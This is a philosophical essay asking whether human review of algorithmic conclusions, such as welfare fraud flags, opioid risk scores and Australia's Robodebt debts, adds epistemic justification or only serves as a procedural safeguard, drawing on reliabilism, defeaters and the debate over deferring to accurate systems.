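# Human Review as a Condition for Justified Algorithmic Inference

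## What it means to call human review an epistemic condition

Public agencies, banks and hospitals use computer models to help draw many of their conclusions about people. A model takes in records about someone and returns a score, label or ranking, which a staff member treats as grounds for a claim, such as that a borrower will default or that a shadow on a scan is a tumour. An algorithmic inference is this step from data, through a model's output, to a claim about a person, thing or event. Laws and internal rules often require human review of such inferences, in which a person inspects, corrects or interrupts the output before or while anyone relies on it.

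An institution might require human review of algorithmic conclusions for two different reasons. It may owe review to the people it judges, in which case review is a procedural safeguard, and omitting it wrongs them even if the conclusion about them is well supported. Or the conclusion may be unjustified, or less well justified, until somebody has reviewed it. Review is then an epistemic condition, meaning one that concerns knowledge and the grounds for belief. The difference matters because a large enough gain in accuracy might make review unnecessary as support for the conclusion, while a duty to the people judged could remain however accurate the model became.

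### From a flag to a claim

Take a benefits agency whose model flags a claimant as a likely fraud. An officer then looks at his file.

The agency starts with data: the claimant's payment history, his declared income, and wage records from the tax office. The model turns these into an output, the flag, which marks his file as resembling past cases of fraud. Someone at the agency then moves from the flag to the claim that he got money by deception. Finally, the agency makes a decision, perhaps to stop his payments and demand the money back. The claim goes further than the flag, because deception requires intent and the wage records may contain no evidence of what he intended. The decision is also separate from the claim. The agency could believe he cheated but take no action because the sum is trivial, or it could withhold one payment without having concluded whether he cheated.

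Justification here applies to a claim and makes it reasonable to accept it as true, which is different from the claim happening to be true. But someone has to accept the claim, and it isn't obvious who that is.

The belief that needs justifying is probably that of the person reading the output, not the model. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, doubt that present systems have beliefs in the full sense, and they argue that the process whose reliability counts includes the reader's own reasoning. Their example is a rescue robot whose display labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude beyond reasonable doubt that the object is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits would be warier. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable way of forming beliefs for one user and an unreliable way for another.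 The same would be true of two fraud officers, only one of whom knows that the agency often matches wage records to the wrong person.

The officer's belief isn't the only one that might need to be justified, either. She might click "confirm" without forming any view, after which the agency lists the man as a fraudster and a debt collector believes the listing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes two relevant proposals. Alvin Goldman suggested that the justification of a group's belief depends on how justified its members' beliefs are and how reliably the group forms its own belief from them. Sanford Goldberg argued that when a hearer takes an informant's word for something, the hearer's justification depends partly on how reliably the informant came to believe it. If they are right, the officer's click gives the agency no justified belief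 on which to base its own, and the collector's belief is less justified as a result, however careful the collector is. The belief to examine is therefore the one the agency acts on, along with how the agency formed it.

### Justification, reliability and defeat

Philosophers have long disagreed about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that it must be something accessible to the believer's mind, such as reasons she could state. Externalists deny this. The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism. In the simplest version that *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor, 2026) sets out, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Reliabilists don't specify an exact threshold for reliability, but it is well above 50% and below 100%, so a justified belief can still be false.

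The standard test case is Laurence BonJour's 1980 example of Norman, a highly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the president is in New York. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified, which BonJour thought was plainly wrong. An agency that runs an accurate but untested model is in much the same position. Beddor is sympathetic to Goldman's reply that Norman has evidence against being clairvoyant, since he would surely have noticed some sign of it by now. On this reply, that evidence undoes the justification his belief would otherwise have. Applied to the agency, the reply would be that anyone who knows how often untested models fail already has a reason not to rely on this one.

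Information that undoes justification in this way is a defeater. Tiozzo, in *A Defense of Doxastic Defeaters*, defines it very broadly as a consideration that reduces or removes a belief's justification. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) gives the example of someone who puts a spoonful from a bowl marked "sugar" in their coffee, finds that it tastes foul, and is no longer justified in believing that the bowl contains sugar. Rebutting defeaters count directly against the belief. In a benefits case, a letter in which the claimant declared his job would rebut the claim that he hid it. Undercutting defeaters break the link between the belief and its grounds without showing that the belief is false. If the officer finds that the wages belong to another man of the same name, the flag is no longer evidence about this claimant, though he might still have cheated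 in some other way.

### What a reviewer can do to a claim

Inspection is the part of review that brings in evidence. The officer may find a defeater, or she may find something that supports the flag, such as a signed form denying any earnings. She may also find nothing, and that can count too, provided that she looked in places where contrary evidence would have shown up if there had been any. (How much it counts depends on how much more often she confirms correct flags than incorrect ones.)

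When a reviewer corrects a claim, she replaces it with a new one. For example, she might conclude that the agency overpaid a recipient through its own error. That claim needs its own support, because the model's accuracy in spotting fraud does not support it.

Interruption does less than either. She puts the case on hold, so for now nobody at the agency relies on the claim. The agency stops holding a belief whose grounds are in doubt and gains time to inspect them, but she hasn't found him innocent and the evidence hasn't changed.

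Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, say that where nobody's sign-off is needed, a reviewer who watches and lets an output through makes no causal difference to it and yet "certifies the output", because the reviewer would have stopped a defective one. That certification is only as good as the assumption that the reviewer would have done so. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, raises a similar problem with the supervision of coding agents: if a regime only asks a person to approve or reject, a person who understands nothing about the output can satisfy it. Lumbroso adds that even a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

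A reviewer can seldom follow the computation itself. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gave the usual definition of this problem. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if there is at least one "epistemically relevant" element of it that the person doesn't then know. A model can therefore be less opaque to the engineer who built it than to the officer, though the engineer usually won't know every relevant step either. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses Humphreys's stricter notion of essential opacity, in which the person's own nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

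*Beyond transparency* (2025) treats opacity as a problem of justification because people lack a proper basis for believing the output, whether the cause is the black box or the limits of human minds. Opacity gives the officer a reason to check the output, but it also prevents her from doing so by retracing the model's steps. She has to test the claim against other evidence, such as the letters in the file, the employer's records and the claimant's own account. If she has access to none of these, her review does nothing to address the opacity.

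### The removal test

A human review is an epistemic condition to the extent that removing it, without changing the model, makes the conclusion less well supported. It is a procedural safeguard if removing it means the person is treated worse.

Suppose the officer sees only the flag and would sign the letter whatever the file contained. Her role is to answer for the letter if the claimant appeals. Removing her would leave the claim exactly as well supported as before, but the claimant would lose the one person who had to answer to him. Suppose instead that an astronomer checks the labels a model has put on images of galaxies. Removing that check would make the catalogue less trustworthy, but it would not wrong the objects being classified. Ratti similarly holds that the benefits of keeping a human in the loop are especially ethical and legal in weapons, public institutions and credit scoring,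 while in science they are also epistemic.

A single review can both improve the grounds for a decision and treat the claimant more fairly. Suppose the officer phones the claimant, and he tells her that he declared the job by letter and when he sent it. The call gives the agency evidence it would otherwise have overlooked, and it gives him a hearing before the agency labels him a fraud.

Removing the review can also leave the conclusion *better* supported. If an officer throws out sound flags on a hunch, the agency's beliefs about fraud become less reliable than they would be with the model alone. The agency might still owe the claimant this review, but nobody could defend it as part of the justification. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, warn of a "MABA-MABA trap", which policymakers fall into when they respond to worries about what an algorithm can't do by adding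 a human to the decision. Whether the human supplies the missing ability has to be checked, and the removal test is one way to do so.

The removal test differs from a superficially similar one in Baum and Laux, who sort human roles by cause. They define a person as "in the loop" (a gate) if the process can't produce an effective decision without her contribution, and "on the loop" (a switch) if the process runs by default and she can prevent, modify or override the result. An officer who must click "approve" on every file is a gate, because no decisions come out without her, but she may not improve the grounds for any claim. To run the removal test on her, one has to imagine that the flags go through without her click, and then compare the grounds for the claims with and without her review.

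### Three strengths of the thesis

The weakest version of the thesis is that human review can add support to an algorithmic conclusion. Hardly anyone needs to deny this. A reliabilist, for example, can accept it because a model plus a competent checker may be a more reliable process than the model alone.

On a stronger version, a conclusion is sometimes unjustified without review. Goldman's account of defeat shows how even a reliabilist could accept this. As Beddor presents the account, a belief is defeated if the believer could have used another reliable process in addition to the one she did use, and would have dropped the belief as a result. Suppose the claimant's letter has been in the file all along and no one has opened it. Reading the file was an available process that would have ended the belief that he hid the job, so the belief is defeated even though the model is as accurate as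 ever.

Goldman thought it implausible that people must use every available process if that includes gathering new evidence. He had in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has, so his view implies no general duty to telephone employers. It is hard to say whether an unread letter in the agency's own files is more like a memory or more like new evidence, since Goldman was thinking of individuals, and quite a lot depends on the answer. Beddor adds that an available process defeats a belief only if the believer has a good reason to use it. That would limit the claim to agencies with some ground for suspicion, such as a known problem with mismatched wage records.

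Goldman's account also has the odd result that a belief is defeated only if review would have overturned it. If the file would have confirmed the flag, the agency's belief is justified even if no one reads the file. The agency therefore has some justified beliefs about fraud and some unjustified ones, and it can tell them apart only by opening the files. A reliabilist can accept this, but an internalist will find it much harder to accept, because the agency has the same reasons for its belief in every case.

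In its strongest form, the thesis is that no algorithmic conclusion is ever justified without human review. Reliabilism rules this out, including computational reliabilism, which applies the theory to computer outputs and relies on validation and track record instead of transparency. Internalism doesn't entail it either without further premises. An internalist wants the believer to have access to her grounds, and those grounds could be published test results that she has read and understood, even if no one has looked at the individual case. And when a sorting machine reads a handwritten postcode that no clerk checks, it would be strange to say, as the thesis requires, that the post office has no justification for thinking the letter is going to Leeds.

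No single text seems to state the whole thesis, so it has to be assembled from several literatures. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, draws on the theory of expertise to argue that a system's output should join a user's own reasons and not replace them, and that this yields an epistemic case for meaningful human oversight. That supports the weak version of the thesis and leans towards the middle one. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends an internalist standard for whole human collectives, because they improve their knowledge by reflecting on what it rests on. This is the most demanding starting point of the group, though reflection by a collective is very different from an officer reading each file. Lumbroso's contrast between approving an output and understanding it is probably closest to the distinction between safeguard and condition, but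 Lumbroso is concerned with how to hold delegated work to account and does not offer a theory of when beliefs are justified. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) also requires more than a checkpoint, defining oversight as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene. But it argues from human well-being, and one could accept its whole argument and still think the unreviewed flag was good evidence.

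## The case that review is part of what justifies an inference

The arguments for treating review as an epistemic condition start from different premises. Some show only that review can help, while others suggest that certain conclusions are unjustified without it. The simplest argument starts from reliabilism, which might seem the theory least likely to support a role for review.

### The reader as part of the process

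If a belief is justified because a reliable process produced it, it matters where that process ends. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who proposed computational reliabilism, attribute reliability to the computation. Schmidt and Blatt use the example of a rescue robot's "door, 100%" label to extend the process to the person reading the output. They therefore distinguish the computer's reliability, which engineers measure with figures such as precision and recall, from the reliability of the human and computer together.

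Suppose the robot labels 100 objects as doors, and 90 of them really are doors. Eight of the ten mistakes are glass panels, and five of the real doors are glass. A novice who accepts every label will have true beliefs 90% of the time. A trained user withholds judgement whenever she sees glass, so she forms 87 beliefs, of which 85 are true, or nearly 98%. If reliability required 95% accuracy, the trained user's beliefs would be justified and the novice's wouldn't, even though they used the same robot.

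Schmidt and Blatt think this threshold should rise with the moral stakes. They draw on pragmatic encroachment, the view that the practical stakes of a belief can affect whether it amounts to knowledge. In the standard example, someone remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and drives home without depositing a cheque. If a delay would lead only to a small fine, it seems right to say that he knows the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, it seems he ought to check first. Similarly, a fraud flag might be enough for an agency that will only send a reminder, but not for one that will prosecute. The view is disputed, and its opponents can say that high stakes change how much evidence one should collect before acting, but not whether the belief is justified.

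However, a user can be part of the process without reviewing its output. A novice who believed everything a 99.9% accurate machine displayed would have very reliable beliefs without checking any of them. Engineers could also program the robot to give no reports about glass, which would remove the trained user's advantage. So the argument supports the weak version of the thesis, that review can add support. It supports the middle version, that some conclusions are unjustified without review, only where the machine is less reliable than required and the reader's knowledge makes up the difference.

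### Outputs as one reason among others

Users often have evidence of their own. A doctor has usually examined the patient before she sees the system's diagnosis, and a fraud officer may remember the claimant's earlier letters. Lange asks what people should do with such reasons when the system is more accurate than they are. One answer is preemption, the view that the system's verdict should replace the user's reasons. The main argument for it is that the system has a better track record. Lange rejects preemption partly because many systems give a verdict without reasons, so a doctor who gives up her own reasoning has no other reasoning to replace it. He also worries that users will infer from a system's general success that its verdict already reflects their evidence, even though the system never received it.

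On his alternative, the total evidence view, an output is a contributory reason that the user combines with her other reasons. He turns this into a rule that the user should defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or revisit that deference on any of four grounds.

- **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which the system has shown its accuracy. A fraud model that its developers tested on salaried staff may be a poor guide to a fruit picker who earns by the crate.
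- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as wage records that keep ending up with the wrong person.
- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable human or machine disagrees. "Comparably" matters here. An officer who does worse than the model on average can't cite her own disagreement as a ground, though an investigator with a strong record could.
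- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. To apply this ground, the officer has to know which data went into the model, which is much easier than knowing how the model combined them.

The rule doesn't quite fit the view behind it. If an output is only one reason among others, the user should weigh all her reasons every time, but under the rule she should defer whenever none of the four grounds applies. A defender of preemption could accept most of this and call the four grounds exceptions.

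A bigger gap for anyone who wants to derive a duty of review is that the grounds mostly concern things the user already knows or has noticed, and the rule doesn't require her to look for more. Lange's epistemic case for oversight is that somebody has to be available to resolve conflicts and catch domain errors. That case also depends on defeaters turning up reasonably often and on people recognising them.

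Lange's account supports the weak thesis for outputs in general, and the middle thesis where one of the four grounds applies and the user defers anyway. It counts against the strongest thesis because default deference can be justified, although Lange thinks few current systems justify it. He cites narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation as the kind that come close.

### The check nobody made

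Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, offers unexpected help with defeaters that nobody has looked for. He does not assume that a person with a justified belief can state a justification, or even that she has one, but his theory does take account of checks that she could have made and didn't.

Beddor (2015), in *Process Reliabilism's Troubles with Defeat*, explains that reliabilists need something like this clause to deal with people who ignore counterevidence. In Beddor's example, Consuela sees a vase that looks red, and a trustworthy informant tells her that it is a white vase under a red light. She ignores the informant and keeps believing that the vase is red. Vision is a reliable process, so simple reliabilism implies that her belief is still justified. The clause avoids this result because she could have given weight to the testimony, and would then have dropped her belief.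 The clause also covers conditionally reliable processes, such as deduction, which tend to give true outputs when their inputs are true.

An officer who hears that the wages belong to another man and ignores it is in Consuela's position. The claimant's unopened letter is a harder case, because Goldman didn't want the clause to cover gathering new evidence. It seems closer to Hilary Kornblith's example of a headstrong young physicist who presents a result and doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection, because he can't bear criticism and isn't listening. Goldman later seemed to agree that the physicist's belief is unjustified. If it is, an agency's belief could also be unjustified when the agency receives a letter and doesn't open it.

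Beddor points out that Goldman may not be entitled to this verdict, because listening to the colleague would bring in new evidence. He also isn't convinced that the verdict is right, since the physicist might be a bad inquirer who nevertheless has a justified belief. A similar question arises about the operators described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), who follow a machine's cue without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. The paper associates this with negligence. But even if an officer is negligent in leaving the letter unopened, it doesn't follow that her belief is unjustified.

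Beddor's main objection to the clause is a counterexample. Harry sees a tree and believes that there is a tree in front of him. He is also very good at predicting what the sceptical philosopher Peter Unger would have advised in 1975, and he admires Unger so much that thinking about this advice would make him suspend judgement about the tree. Harry's predictions are reliable, and he could have made one without any research. The clause therefore implies that his belief is defeated, even though he has no good reason to doubt it. To answer the objection that the process has to act on the belief directly, Beddor treats the prediction and the resulting suspension of judgement as a single process. This process counts as reliable because it produces no beliefs, and therefore no false ones.

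This causes trouble for the argument from available review. Suppose the agency could send flags to a committee that suspends judgement whenever a member raises a doubt, and a member always does. The committee never believes anything false. If it counts as an available process, it removes the justification for every flag, including the accurate ones. The opposite problem arises with officers who never change their minds. Their review would have left the agency's belief in place, so under the clause it defeats nothing, and an agency could protect its beliefs by hiring stubborn reviewers, which shouldn't be possible.

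*Defeaters and the generality problem* (2021) offers reliabilists a way to do without the clause. It treats defeat as a special case of the problem of deciding which description of a process determines its reliability. A reliabilist would then ask how often people reach the truth by "accepting a flag while leaving the claimant's letter unopened", instead of by "accepting a flag". Beddor had already resisted this kind of move, on the grounds that common sense would describe Consuela as simply using her eyes and that there are endless other cases to redescribe.

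*Reliabilism and Defeat* raises the further worry that a belief might not count as unreliably formed even if ignored counterevidence affects which cases one compares it with. For an agency, this is partly an empirical matter. Accepting flags without opening the letters on file could still be quite reliable if the letters would clear the claimant one time in fifty, but it isn't if they would do so one time in three. The argument therefore supports the middle thesis for kinds of case in which unread material would often overturn the output. This conclusion is weaker than the one Goldman's clause seemed to support, but it avoids the problems raised by the committee and the stubborn officers.

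### Norman and Truetemp

Sometimes a person has no evidence to check, as with BonJour's clairvoyant Norman. Keith Lehrer gave an example in 1990 that is closer to computing. A surgeon secretly implants a device in the head of a man called Truetemp. The device measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it, which he accepts without wondering where they come from. Lehrer thought that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, although he is almost always right.

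Reliabilists can answer the Truetemp case as Goldman answered the Norman case, by saying that Truetemp has a defeater. Jack Lyons instead defends a version of reliabilism on which neither man's belief was justified to begin with.

Neither response would require Truetemp to check each temperature. He could compare his thoughts with a thermometer for a few days, and would then be as entitled to trust the next thought as anyone who trusts a tested instrument. So these cases support the middle thesis only for systems that nobody has assessed, and give hardly any support to reviewing individual outputs. The comparison with institutions is also loose, because an agency knows that it is using a model and will normally have seen some test results, however poor.

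### Tracking and tracing

Ratti describes what assessing a system can involve in science by adapting two conditions for human control that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in the debate about autonomous weapons. Under the tracking condition, a method or instrument must respond to the standards that the relevant scientists accept. Under the tracing condition, at least one scientist must be able to follow how it works in terms of those standards. Biologists using the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA, can compare each step with a benchmark and explain how they got the final product. By contrast, an image classifier that detected cancer from a non-medical mark in the pictures could be very accurate on its test data and still fail the tracking condition.

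Control of this kind comes in degrees and depends on the goal. In cancer genomics, biologists can't translate a large model into a mechanism, so they have little control over it as a source of explanations. They can still compare its tumour classifications with clinical and laboratory measures, which gives them control over it as a classifier. A benefits agency could similarly ask whether its flags respond to undeclared income or to something else, such as how often people move house.

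Ratti says that control doesn't imply success, since scientists may understand an instrument perfectly well and find that it is no good. But control makes problems easier to spot, which is the weak thesis applied to whole methods. He adds that models also influence standards. Machine learning is better suited to prediction and classification than to mechanistic explanation, so biologists who use it may come to put those goals first. Something similar could happen at the agency. Intent is hard to establish, so staff might gradually start to treat a discrepancy between two databases, which is easy to compute, as the thing they were looking for.

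### What only the patient can say

*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) applies the tracking condition to NarxCare, an American system that scores patients for the risk of opioid addiction or misuse. Doctors and pharmacists see the score alongside the patient's records. The full list of inputs isn't public, but it reportedly includes how far the patient has travelled to a doctor or pharmacy. A long journey can be a sign that someone is collecting prescriptions from several doctors, or that they live in the countryside or need a specialist. In one study the paper cites, 20% of the patients the system flagged for apparent "doctor shopping" had a cancer diagnosis.

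Better inputs might fix some of this. But Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that some of the relevant information can come only from patients, such as what it is like to live with their illness and what else is happening in their lives. They describe a woman with endometriosis whom a hospital discharged after seeing her high score, without giving her a chance to explain. The score later turned out to include her pet's medication. A short conversation might have been enough to undercut the score.

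The paper describes three ways such knowledge gets lost. Clinicians may treat patients as sources of data and ignore what they have to say. Patients who are repeatedly dismissed may lose the confidence and ability to contribute. Others could still contribute but say only what they expect the clinician to take seriously. If patients have stopped volunteering information, a clinician can ask a few questions, hear nothing against the score, and think she has checked it, even though her questions had little chance of turning anything up. The paper's evidence for this is limited. It cites research in which clinicians reported cutting conversations short after a worrying score, but its account of what patients then do is largely inference.

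Doctors are also under pressure, because they may face legal liability or lose their licence if they prescribe opioids to a high-scoring patient. Officially, NarxCare only supports decisions and a qualified person makes every one, but that person has strong reasons to follow the score.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio are mainly concerned with responsibility and justice, so their argument bears on justification only with the added premise that patients' accounts are informative. Some people who want opioids will lie to get them, which is one reason an objective-looking score appeals to clinicians. Review adds support only if the clinician can tell true accounts from false ones at least some of the time. If she can, the argument supports the middle thesis for claims that depend on what only the patient knows. It doesn't extend to all of medicine. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio accept that the patient's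 testimony may matter much less in radiology, for example.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government's officers no longer collect the evidence they once did. Between 2015 and 2019, the country's welfare agency compared the earnings people had reported to it with annual income data from the tax office. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, which the annual data didn't show. If a person didn't supply payslips or other details, the agency spread the annual income evenly over the recorded period of work, often a full year, and calculated a debt from the result.

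A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The tax office would have a record of A$26,000. Unless her employer had given exact dates, averaging would turn this into A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and she would appear to have hidden A$13,000.

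The tax record and the arithmetic are correct, but the same annual total fits many fortnightly patterns, and whether she owes anything depends on which one is real. Averaging would have worked for someone with a steady salary. But many people on benefits have irregular work, so the method was least accurate for the people it was meant for.

Before Robodebt, officers normally looked into a discrepancy before raising a debt. They could ask the person about it and require the employer to hand over payroll records showing what the person had earned and when. They sometimes used averages too, but on a much smaller scale. Under Robodebt, the agency largely stopped contacting employers and left people to find their own payslips, some of which were years old. If someone didn't reply, the agency used the average. But not replying is very weak evidence of steady earnings, since people may not reply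 because they have moved or can't find the documents.

Deanna Amato sued the Commonwealth over the agency's claim that she owed about A$2,750. During the litigation, the agency obtained her actual pay details and the figure fell to less than two dollars. The government conceded the case, and in November 2019 the Federal Court declared the demand invalid because the evidence before the decision-maker could not show that she owed the debt. Nothing in that evidence supported the assumption that she had earned her income evenly. Both sides had agreed to the court's orders, so the reasoning was never tested in a contested judgment.

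The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found the scheme neither fair nor legal. It criticised the agency for making recipients disprove debts it had never established. It also named the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm.

That last finding supports only a limited conclusion. In the scheme's first phase, in 2015, officers still processed cases by hand, but they applied the averages themselves, so the claims were no better supported than the later automated ones. Officers had made a difference when they obtained the payroll records. By the removal test, those enquiries were an epistemic condition for claims about people with irregular earnings, and Robodebt is good evidence for the middle thesis in that setting.

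### Every output, or assessment somewhere?

One careful assessment before the scheme began could have prevented the Robodebt debts. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that debts based on averaging would not comply with the legislation. A comparison with a few hundred real payroll records would also have shown how far the averages were from actual fortnightly earnings. The agency could have discovered that the method was bad without reading every claimant's file. But if it had rejected the method, it would have had no evidence of fortnightly earnings and would have had to get that evidence for each person.

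Schmidt and Blatt would have most of the assessment focus on the system rather than on individual outputs. Ordinary users can't judge a complex system, so they need certifiers, expert institutions that test systems against accepted standards. Developers would give certifiers a "construction model" listing the system's main parts and design choices, the problems they expect, and what they have done about them. Certification would also cover the training of users. It would provide an independent check on the system, as a wall thermometer could for Truetemp, and would meet much of what Ratti asks for.

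A certificate is useful only if the case meets the conditions it covers, and somebody may have to notice when it doesn't. The rescue robot also produces a radiation map, which its developers currently design to detect radiation from solid objects. A police officer who sends the robot into a contaminated laboratory has to realise that some of the radiation may be coming from something else. She needs to know about the room to realise this, but she doesn't need to check each reading. The same is true of Lange's ground of domain mismatch. Novel evidence is different, because nobody can certify in advance that a particular claimant never wrote a letter.

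In *Why Are Human Epistemic Agents Not Displaced in Machine Learning Scientific Inquiries?*, Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026) argue for a human role in all scientific uses of machine learning. They hold that displacement comes in degrees, and that creating, testing and interpreting a model's outputs can't be outsourced to the models. If this is right, every scientific conclusion drawn using machine learning depends on human assessment somewhere. But their argument rests partly on descriptions of how scientists currently work, and those practices may change as models take over more of the testing. The argument also doesn't establish which outputs, if any, a person has to inspect.

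At most, these arguments show that somebody must check the individual case when the claim depends on facts missing from the model's data, those facts contradict the output fairly often, and nothing else supplies them. They don't show that a person must review every output. The missing facts can sometimes come from another source. If employers had reported each fortnight's pay directly to the welfare agency, the agency could have calculated what most people were owed without asking an officer to find out what they had earned.

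## The case that a reliable system needs no human review

If an agency had all the data it needed and its calculations were right more often than an officer's findings, it would be hard to see what the officer's review could add. Computational reliabilism is the best-developed theory under which someone can be justified in believing a computer's result that nobody has checked.

### Justification without inspection

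Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations. On their definition, a person S is justified in believing p at time t if the belief results from m, where p is a proposition about a simulation's results and m is a reliable simulation. *Beyond transparency* extends the theory to algorithms in general, including machine learning, and replaces "if" with "if and only if". A person is then justified in believing an output just in case a reliable algorithm produced it, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. (Neither version sets a threshold, as Schmidt and Blatt complain.)

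Read literally, the "only if" in the definition is too strong. Suppose an unreliable model flags a claimant and the officer then finds his signed confession. The definition implies that she still isn't justified in believing he cheated. It is more sensible to apply the definition only to beliefs based solely on the algorithm's output. Human review can then add justification when the algorithm is unreliable, and the theory implies only that a reliable algorithm doesn't need it.

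Durán and Formanek propose the theory because nobody can inspect most computations. They take Humphreys's epistemic opacity to mean that a person can't access and survey all the steps of a justification. To be surveyed, the steps must be finite in length and checkable in finite time. Someone who knows a processor's circuits could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". Nobody could do that for a climate simulation, and if justification required it, scientists would not be justified in believing the simulation's results. Mathematicians similarly can't check a claim about all the natural numbers one number at a time, so they use methods such as induction. Durán and Formanek look to procedures external to the computation for a comparable way to justify the results of simulations.

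### What takes the place of inspection

Durán and Formanek list four sources of reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification tests whether the program correctly solves the model's equations, and validation compares its results with measurements of the world. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers build models with different structures and see whether they agree, as one team did with two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. Agreement suggests that a result doesn't come from one model's simplifications. The other two are a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. They offer no way to measure how much reliability each source provides.

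This argument moves human assessment from the outputs to the system and its tests. Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that a process is reliable, so Durán and Formanek think it can't explain why scientists bother with validation. On their version, the user of a simulation needn't justify the method, but a researcher who claims that a test shows the method is reliable must give reasons for trusting the test. Those reasons may depend on further tests, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

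*Beyond transparency* sorts the indicators of reliability into three types: technical performance, the use of established scientific knowledge, and acceptance by the relevant community after debate and replication. It argues that technical performance isn't enough, and gives the example of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Wu and Zhang used about 1,850 ID photos and reported a score of 0.954. The chapter treats this as 95% accuracy, but it is the area under the curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a random criminal's photo above a random non-criminal's. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found some real pattern in the photos.

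The chapter nevertheless calls the network unreliable, because nothing connects its categories to what researchers know about crime. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of reliability. If the network also labelled new faces correctly, its outputs would be true most of the time, whatever criminologists thought of it. The best reply is that reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, not a record of past accuracy, and that without any theory there is little reason to expect success beyond one set of photos. But this reply treats the indicators as evidence of reliability rather than part of what reliability is.

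Expert knowledge can still matter a great deal. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that models predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die classified people with asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more intensively, but a doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed someone. An expert can catch this mistake once for every patient. However, the researchers caught it by using models whose rules people could read, and a purely external assessment might not have included such models.

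Humphreys raised a different problem, that one egregious error may be enough to stop us regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it barely changes the success rate. Durán, in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after its launch in 1996. Software that had worked on Ariane 4 stored horizontal velocity in a format too small for the new rocket's values. Durán replies that serious errors like this occur when an indicator is missing, inadequate or incorrect. He also suggests running the algorithm again, since an error that recurs is probably systematic rather than bad luck.

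A benefits agency would learn very little from rerunning its fraud model, because most such models return the same flag for the same file, so every wrong flag would recur. Durán also assumes that the relevant community can recognise a serious error. Such errors are easy to recognise with a rocket, but a wrong fraud flag looks like any other flag until somebody opens the file.

### The track-record argument

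Preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, goes further than computational reliabilism because it implies that a less accurate reviewer should not intervene. The argument for it goes back to the political philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by judging for themselves. He compared this to arbitration, where the parties defeat the purpose if they keep weighing the arguments after the ruling. Linda Zagzebski applied the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), and she allows that an authority can be an object as well as a person. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) states her thesis that someone who realises that an authority believes p should adopt the belief and let this fact replace all previous reasons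 bearing on p.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 files and wants to know whether it overpaid the claimant in each one. The model gets 900 right, and an officer working alone gets 700. If their errors are independent, they disagree about 340 files, and the model is right about 270 of these. An officer who always defers to the model will be right 900 times. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, chosen roughly at random, she gains 35 correct answers and loses 135, which leaves her with 800.

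More generally, let *a* be the model's accuracy, *v* the share of all files on which she overrides it, and *r* the share of her overrides that are correct. The resulting accuracy is *a* + *v*(2*r* − 1), so overriding helps only if more than half of her overrides are correct. The track-record argument must assume that she can't tell which cases are the exceptions. If she overrides only 40 files, in each case because the wages seem to belong to somebody else, and she is right about 30 of them, accuracy rises to 92%, even though the model is far better than she is on average.

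Even an officer who can't pick out the exceptions shouldn't discard her own view completely. In this example, the model is right about 90% of all files but only 79% of those where she disagrees. Deferring still gives her the best answer, but an agency that wanted to be 90% sure before prosecuting would have a reason to look again at the files where she disagrees. Strict preemption discards the information her disagreement provides, while Lange's alternative keeps it by treating the output as one reason among others.

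Preemption is more convincing when the verdict already takes the officer's reasons into account. Raz warned against counting the same reasons twice, since an arbitrator's ruling already reflects the parties' arguments. An officer makes this mistake if she treats a gap in the wage records as extra support for a flag based on those records, but not if she considers a letter the model never received.

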